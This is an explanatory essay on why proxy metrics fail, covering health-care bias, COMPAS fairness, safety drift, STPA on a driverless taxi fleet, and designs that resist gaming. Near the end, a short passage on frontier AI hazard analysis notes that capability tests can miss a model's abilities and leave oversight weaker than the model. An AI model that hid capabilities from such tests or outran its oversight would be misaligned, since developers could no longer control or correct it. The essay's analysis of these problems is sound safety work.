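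*Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* reports results for 1,024 patients from the health cost data, half of them Black and half White. Among high-risk patients, the groups differed by 0.47 when total cost was the label, meaning one group needed about 1.4 times as many records as the other. With chronic conditions as the label, there was no clear difference (the confidence interval ran from −0.04 to 0.16). Among low-risk patients, the groups differed under every label, but least with chronic conditions.

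AEquity's main advantage is that it can raise a warning from a small sample. But a small difference between groups does not prove that a label measures need. Black and White patients with hay fever might have very similar records, but hay fever would still be a poor way to choose people for intensive care management. A large difference could come from a distorted label or from a real difference in illness, and AEquity cannot identify which. Developers who find a distorted label still need a better one.

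### When people disagree about the goal

All these methods assume that people agree on what they want to measure. Jacobs and Wallach call a construct *contested* when people understand it in conflicting ways, and fairness is their main example. Journalists found that COMPAS wrongly rated Black defendants as high-risk more often than it did White defendants. Its developer, Northpointe, replied that a high-risk rating meant the same probability of re-arrest for both groups.

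A simple example shows why the score could not satisfy both sides. Suppose police later re-arrest 50 of 100 defendants in one group and 20 of 100 in another. In both groups, the score flags 80 per cent of those whom police re-arrest, and 80 per cent of those it flags are re-arrested:

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants flagged | 50 | 20 |
| Flagged and re-arrested | 40 | 16 |
| Flagged but not re-arrested | 10 | 4 |
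| Share of those not re-arrested who were flagged | 10 of 50, or 20% | 4 of 80, or 5% |

Flagged people are equally likely to be re-arrested in both groups, but among people who are not re-arrested, those in group 1 are four times as likely to be flagged. Raising group 2's rate of wrongful flags to 20 per cent, to match group 1's, would mean wrongly flagging 16 people instead of 4, and only half of those flagged in group 2 would then be re-arrested. More data would make these percentages more precise but would not settle which of them should be equal. Jacobs and Wallach argue that people should debate such choices openly as questions of value, because those most affected may be unable to follow a mathematical dispute.

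The IRS faced a similar choice about what to look for. Elzayn and colleagues trace much of the racial disparity in audits among people who claim the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for low-paid workers, to a policy of looking mainly for wrongly claimed credits. They calculate that auditing the same number of claimants but targeting all underreported tax would detect more unpaid tax and reduce Black taxpayers' share of audits. Each audit would cost more because auditors would spend more time on business income. The random audits let researchers estimate these effects, but officials still have to decide how much each one matters.

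## Mapping what a metric leaves out

A validity test helps most when someone already suspects what a metric is missing and has data on it. Safety engineers often have neither the suspicion nor the data, because the accident they want to prevent has never happened. They can instead map who controls what in the system, work out how harm could arise, and then check which of those dangers would change the metric.

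### How organisations drift towards danger

Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, pictures everyday work as movement inside a space with three boundaries. An organisation that crosses the first goes bankrupt, one that crosses the second gives its staff more work than they can bear, and one that crosses the third has accidents.

Managers cut costs to avoid bankruptcy, and staff find easier ways to work to avoid overload. People also vary how they work from day to day, which Rasmussen compares to the random movement of gas molecules. Because the two pressures push work away from the boundaries of bankruptcy and overload, it gradually drifts towards the boundary where accidents happen.

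An accident can happen without anyone being reckless. Rasmussen's main example is the ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge, Belgium, in 1987. A shipyard had added equipment that made the ship heavier, managers had put crews under time pressure, and passenger numbers had exceeded the limit. The people responsible worked in different departments and companies. Each was trying to do a normal job cheaply, and none could see how their decisions combined.

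Safeguards can hide the drift. Suppose a dangerous fault occurs ten times a year at a plant with three independent safeguards, each of which misses one fault in 100. With all three working, the plant has an accident about once in 100,000 years. With one out of order, it has an accident about once in 1,000 years, and with two out, about once in ten. Even with only one safeguard left, the plant has a 37 per cent chance of going a decade without an accident. Managers who watch only the accident count will probably not notice the loss of the first safeguard, and may not notice the loss of the second.

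Rasmussen's general rule is that "no control system will perform better than its measuring channel." He doubts that wider safety margins help for long, because people adapt and use up the extra room. Safety campaigns work only while someone keeps up the pressure. He prefers to identify the boundary of safe operation, make it visible to the people near it, and let them practise coping there.

Rasmussen’s evidence comes largely from investigations of disasters, including Bhopal and Chernobyl. These investigations show that drift can precede an accident, but not how many organisations under the same pressure notice the danger and recover. *Modeling Rasmussen’s Dynamic Modeling Problem* uses a computer simulation to reproduce the drift he described. The result is evidence that his account is coherent, but it doesn’t show that drift is common.

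### Errors of abstraction

People who design algorithms can lose sight of the wider system before anyone uses their product. In *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (2019), Andrew Selbst and colleagues list five errors, which they call traps, that designers make when they reduce a social setting to inputs and outputs. The examples in the table come from cases in earlier sections:

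| Trap | The designers' error | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Framing | They model the algorithm but not the people who act on its results | Testing a hospital's risk score without the doctors and rules that decide who enrols |
| Portability | They reuse a tool where conditions differ | Moving a crime forecast to a city where victims report less |
| Formalism | They treat a disputed idea as a formula | Choosing one definition of fairness for COMPAS and considering the matter settled |
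| Ripple effect | They ignore how the tool changes behaviour | Ranking engineers by tokens and expecting them to work as before |
| Solutionism | They assume that technology is the answer | Improving the risk score for a care programme that does not help its patients |

The list is a useful reminder, but designers still need a way to find the missing parts, and one option is to draw them. In *Visibility Allocation Systems*, Ionescu, Forsberg and colleagues (2025) adapt data-flow diagrams to systems that decide what people see online. Conventional diagrams treat users as outside sources of data, while the adapted ones show people and society taking part in the processes. A diagram of a video platform therefore includes the events and interviews that lead someone to make a video.

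*Measuring the Machine* (Johnson, 2026), a thesis on evaluating AI, adds a step that would help with almost any proxy. Evaluators mark on their map what they can and cannot observe, then write down which proxies they are assuming. The employment office can observe local vacancies, even though the placement count omits them, but it cannot observe what visitors would have done without help, so it has to make an assumption about that.

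### STPA on a fleet of driverless taxis

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method developed by the MIT engineer Nancy Leveson, identifies decisions that could cause harm, which a map of data flows does not show. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) treats accidents as failures of control, which can happen even when every part works as designed. In one of its examples, the Mars Polar Lander unfolded its legs and the sensors on them gave a false signal, as engineers knew they would. The software treated the signal as a landing and shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface.

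The method has four steps. Imagine an operator with 1,000 driverless taxis, whose board and regulator judge it by injury crashes per mile.

**Losses and hazards.** Analysts first ask everyone with a stake in the system what they want to avoid losing. Here the *losses* are death or injury, damage to property, and delays to emergency services and other traffic. A *hazard* is a state of the system that leads to a loss under the worst outside conditions. It has to be something the operator can influence, so fog is not a hazard, but driving too fast in fog is. Leveson and Thomas advise keeping the list to about seven to ten hazards. Analysts then turn each one round to get a *constraint*, a condition that the system must meet:

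| Hazard | Constraint |
|---|---|
| A taxi is too close to a person or object for its speed | Taxis must keep a safe distance |
| A taxi is in an area closed to traffic | Taxis must stay out of closed areas |
| A stationary taxi blocks a route that others need | A stopped taxi must clear the lane within a set time |
| Many taxis are stuck at the same time | The number stuck must never exceed what staff can clear promptly |

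Next, analysts draw the control structure, a diagram of who controls whom, with commands pointing down and feedback pointing up. The regulator grants permits to the taxi operator, whose managers decide where the taxis run and how many remote assistants to employ. The assistants advise taxis that get stuck, and the driving software steers and brakes. Each controller acts on a *process model*, its estimate of the state of whatever it controls. At Texas City, the tower operator's process model was that the tower held about eight feet of liquid.

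Injury crashes per mile is one line of feedback to the managers and the regulator. Drawing the diagram can reveal missing lines. For example, firefighters know at once when a taxi is blocking them, but they may have no quick way to reach the remote assistants.

**Unsafe control actions.** A command can be unsafe in four ways, and analysts check each command against all of them. For the software's command to stop the taxi, they might find:

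| Type | Example |
|---|---|
| The controller does not give the command | The taxi keeps going when a police officer signals it to stop |
| The controller gives the command | The taxi stops in a single lane with a fire engine behind it |
| The command comes too early, too late or out of order | The taxi stops only after it has passed the cones |
| The command ends too soon or lasts too long | The taxi stays put after the officer waves it on |

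Each entry needs a context because stopping is dangerous only in some situations. Leveson and Thomas say that these four categories are provably complete, so every unsafe command fits one of them, but analysts still have to identify the relevant contexts, such as the fire engine.

Finally, analysts identify loss scenarios by working out why each unsafe action might happen and why a correct command might have no effect. An unsafe action may happen because the controller is faulty, follows a bad rule or has a false process model.

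Suppose the operator has five remote assistants, who each need two minutes to help a taxi. Together they can handle 150 requests an hour. They normally get 60 an hour, so they are busy only 40 per cent of the time, and a manager might reasonably consider cutting a post. Then a power cut turns off the traffic signals and all 1,000 taxis ask for help at once. The last one waits six hours and 40 minutes, because the staffing plan was based on requests arriving separately.

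The managers' own decisions can also be unsafe. They might open a freeway service because the crash rate is low, even though that rate covers only miles driven on city streets. Their process model would then be wrong even though the figure was accurate.

The analysts can now compare the hazards with the metric:

| Hazard | When it affects injury crashes per mile | More direct feedback |
|---|---|---|
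| Too close to a person or object | Only if someone is hurt | Near misses and hard braking |
| In a closed area | Only if someone is hurt in a crash there | Entries into closed areas |
| Blocking a route | Only if someone is hurt in a crash with the taxi | Minutes blocked, as recorded by emergency services |
| Many taxis stuck | Hardly ever | Largest number stuck at one time |

The crash rate still measures the harm from collisions well, but an operator under pressure to lower it could program the taxis to stop whenever their software has low confidence in its decision. Injury crashes might fall by a tenth while blocked roads doubled, and the board would see only an improvement. Waymo's cars have already entered closed roads and stopped in traffic during a power cut.

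### Monitoring what must stay true

An STPA describes a system at the time of the analysis, but systems change. Leveson therefore proposes *assumption-based leading indicators*. Engineers list the assumptions that must remain true for the design to be safe, then monitor each one. In *A systems approach to risk management through leading safety indicators* (Leveson, 2015), she argues that decades of work on general indicators, such as maintenance backlogs, have achieved little because the important warning signs differ from system to system.

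Her handbook with Thomas takes examples from TCAS, the system that warns pilots of impending collisions with other aircraft. Its designers required it to handle closing speeds of up to 1,200 knots because they assumed that no airliner flies faster than 600. They also assumed that, for the next 20 years, there would be at most 24 aircraft within five nautical miles. Faster aircraft or denser traffic would undermine the design even if every part still worked.

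In 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany after the onboard collision avoidance system (TCAS) and a ground controller gave conflicting instructions. The system's safety depended on the assumptions that two controllers would be on duty, that pilots would obey TCAS when instructions conflicted, and that airlines would train them to do so. According to Leveson and Thomas, the Swiss control centre had been leaving one controller alone at night for some time, and the airline involved had long failed to provide the training. Anyone who checked could have found both problems before the collision.

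For each assumption, engineers record how and when to check it and what to do if it turns out to be false. Some checks are periodic. Others follow a *signpost*, a specific event that could make the assumption false. The taxi operator's list might include:

| Assumption | Check | Planned response |
|---|---|---|
| Requests for help never exceed 150 an hour | Every power cut, plus a yearly drill | Add assistants or run fewer taxis |
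| The software recognises the layouts that road crews use | Whenever the highway agency changes them | Keep taxis off the affected roads |
| Firefighters know how to move a stopped taxi | A yearly survey of fire stations | Repeat the training |
| Miles on city streets are a fair guide to new routes | Before each expansion | Test the new routes separately |

The last row concerns the metric itself. A hospital could have made a similar entry for its risk score, stating the assumption that a dollar of spending indicates the same amount of illness in every group of patients. Writing that down would have given someone a reason to check whether it was true.

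Regulators cannot use indicators made for one system to compare sites, which was also a complaint about the upper tiers of the oil industry's process safety standard. An industry probably needs some common counts as well, even if they are less informative about any particular plant.

Monitoring is also useless if nobody acts on it. Two years before the 1984 gas release at Bhopal, an audit noted many of the faults that later contributed to it, including inoperable safety devices, but managers did not make sure anyone fixed them. After the plant turned off the refrigeration for its most dangerous chemical, staff raised the temperature at which the alarm would sound. Leveson recommends agreeing on the response before an assumption fails, because people under pressure tend to explain bad news away. She and Thomas add that someone independent of the project's managers may need to do the checking.

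### Evidence for STPA and objections to it

Older methods of hazard analysis mostly focus on broken parts. In *failure mode and effects analysis* (FMEA), engineers list how each component can fail and what would follow. In *fault tree analysis*, they work backwards from an accident to the combinations of events that could cause it. According to slides published by INCOSE, a professional body for systems engineers, FMEA includes failures that endanger nobody, while STPA adds dangerous situations in which nothing has failed. An example of such a situation is a taxi that stops in front of a fire engine, exactly as programmed.

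Leveson and Thomas write that in every comparison, analysts using their method, STPA, found all the accident scenarios that the older methods found and many more, at much lower cost. This is the developers' assessment of their own work, and for details they refer readers to presentations at MIT's own STPA workshops.

In some of these comparisons, the system had already had an accident that nobody had told the analysts about, and Leveson and Thomas report that only STPA found its cause. That is a better test than counting hazards, because the analysts could not work backwards from a known answer. FMEA goes through the components one by one, while STPA starts from the whole system. If FMEA catches failures that an STPA team overlooks, a company would do better to use both methods than to replace one with the other. The number of hazards found is also only a proxy for safety, since engineers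 still have to act on those hazards to prevent accidents.

Researchers have recently begun to apply STPA to advanced AI. In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius (2025) notes that leading AI companies publish safety frameworks but do not detail any structured way of identifying hazards. He applied STPA to a published safety argument for an AI system and concluded that it can reveal causes that unstructured analysis may miss. He recommends using it alongside capability tests and emergency procedures. Unstructured analysis is a fairly weak baseline, but by his account it is the relevant one for these companies.

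*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) derives the constraint that AI developers' safeguards and oversight must at all times match or exceed the model's actual capabilities and autonomy. This is demanding because developers learn what a model can actually do from tests, which are proxies, and a test that misses an ability would leave the safeguards too weak. A developer who adopted the constraint would need to keep checking that its tests are good enough.

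An obvious objection is the amount of work. If the taxi fleet has 20 kinds of command, analysts have to consider 80 combinations of command and error type. With two dangerous contexts for each combination and five possible causes for each context, they have 800 scenarios. Leveson and Thomas reply that analysts can start with a coarse model and add detail only where it matters, and that good design removes many of the dangers, leaving fewer to monitor. Leveson wrote the TCAS specification, including its assumptions, in her spare time over a few months. But she had already helped to certify the system, and most companies have no one with that experience.

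The results also depend on who does the analysis. A team that never speaks to firefighters may not list blocked roads as a hazard. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) proposes a more formal way of writing scenarios, partly to help beginners who get stuck and partly so that reviewers can find gaps. The repeated steps also catch some mistakes. For example, analysts who wrongly label a command as feedback will usually meet the same problem when they consider missing feedback. A fixed format helps less when the team has left someone out, because nobody then knows that a loss is missing from the list.

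The most serious objection is that STPA gives no probabilities. A company with 800 scenarios cannot fix them all at once, and a worst-case analysis does not show which are likely. Leveson and Thomas suggest ranking scenarios by the severity of the loss and using expert judgement, because estimates of rare events are often guesses that look precise. Leveson cites the Boeing 787's batteries, which were estimated to malfunction once in 10 million flight hours but did so twice in the first 52,000. If the estimate had been right, the chance of at least two malfunctions in that time would have been about one in 74,000.

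This is a good argument against trusting a tiny calculated probability, but a weaker one against using measured frequencies. A city deciding whether to allow robotaxis at all needs to know how many injuries they prevent. It can get that number from the crash rate, at least for collisions on ordinary streets, but not from STPA, which is better suited to finding what else the city should measure.

### Metrics that are harder to distort

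Once analysts know what a metric omits, they still have to choose what to reward. Manheim suggests starting with a *pre-mortem*: before introducing a metric, its designers imagine that it has failed and work out how people gamed it. He also describes several ways to make gaming harder, each with its own weakness:

| Design | Advantage | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Several measures | Neglecting one part of the goal has a cost | The same trick improves all of them, or staff cannot tell what matters |
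| Secret measures | People cannot aim at a target they do not know | They work it out, or someone leaks it |
| Measures chosen afterwards | Gaming may count for nothing | Judges use their discretion to favour people |
| Random weights | Gaming one measure pays less | People see the rewards as unfair and stop trying |
| Human judgement | Reviewers notice what nobody thought to count | Staff flatter the reviewers, or rivals mark each other down |
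| A fixed standard instead of a maximum | There is no reward for extreme scores | People cheat to reach the standard, or stop once they have |

Manheim points out that if reading and arithmetic each make up half of a school's score, science and art don't count towards it. Even a crude measure of time spent on art would reduce the pressure to drop it. But testing more subjects doesn't stop pupils from cheating. The taxi regulator would have the same problem if it added blocked roads and closed areas to its crash rate but relied on the operator's own reports for all three, because an operator could improve every figure by hiding incidents.

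Keeping the official test profiles secret would have defeated Volkswagen's software, which worked only if the profiles were known in advance. Secrecy works best when a measure is used once, as with an exam that has new questions each year. People still need to know the goal, since they have nothing to work towards if they know neither the measure nor the purpose. Public regulators can keep less secret than companies can, because the law may require them to publish their criteria.

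Choosing the measure after the event raises similar worries about fairness. Manheim's remedy is to limit the regulator's choice. The regulator could publish a list of measures in advance, then let an independent panel drop or reduce the weight of any that the operator appears to have manipulated. The operator would know the rules but could not count on a reward for gaming them. Waiting to choose the measure also delays feedback, and people learn less from feedback that arrives months later.

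A lottery removes the panel's discretion. Suppose the regulator publishes five measures and draws one at random at the end of each quarter to decide a $30,000 bonus. Manipulating one measure costs the operator $10,000, so it would gain $20,000 by cheating if it knew which measure would count. With a random draw, the expected bonus from manipulating one measure is $6,000, so cheating loses $4,000 on average. A real improvement that affects all five measures still earns the full $30,000. However, an honest improvement that costs $10,000 and affects only one measure also loses $4,000 on average, so the lottery discourages some useful work too.

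A fixed standard suits goals where more is not always better. A salesperson with a fixed target has less reason to pester customers than one who earns more for every sale. But people can still cheat to meet a fixed standard, as Volkswagen did with the emissions limit. Limits can also turn into targets. Manheim gives the example of airline crews' working hours. Once regulators set a maximum, airlines tried to schedule their staff as close to it as possible, and some crews may now work longer than before.

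Sometimes the best choice is to keep measuring but stop rewarding the result. A company can use performance figures to pair struggling employees with colleagues who are doing well, with no bonus attached. That arrangement can be hard to maintain. British schools began using a short phonics check to find six-year-olds who needed help with reading, but according to Manheim, it soon became a way to grade their teachers.
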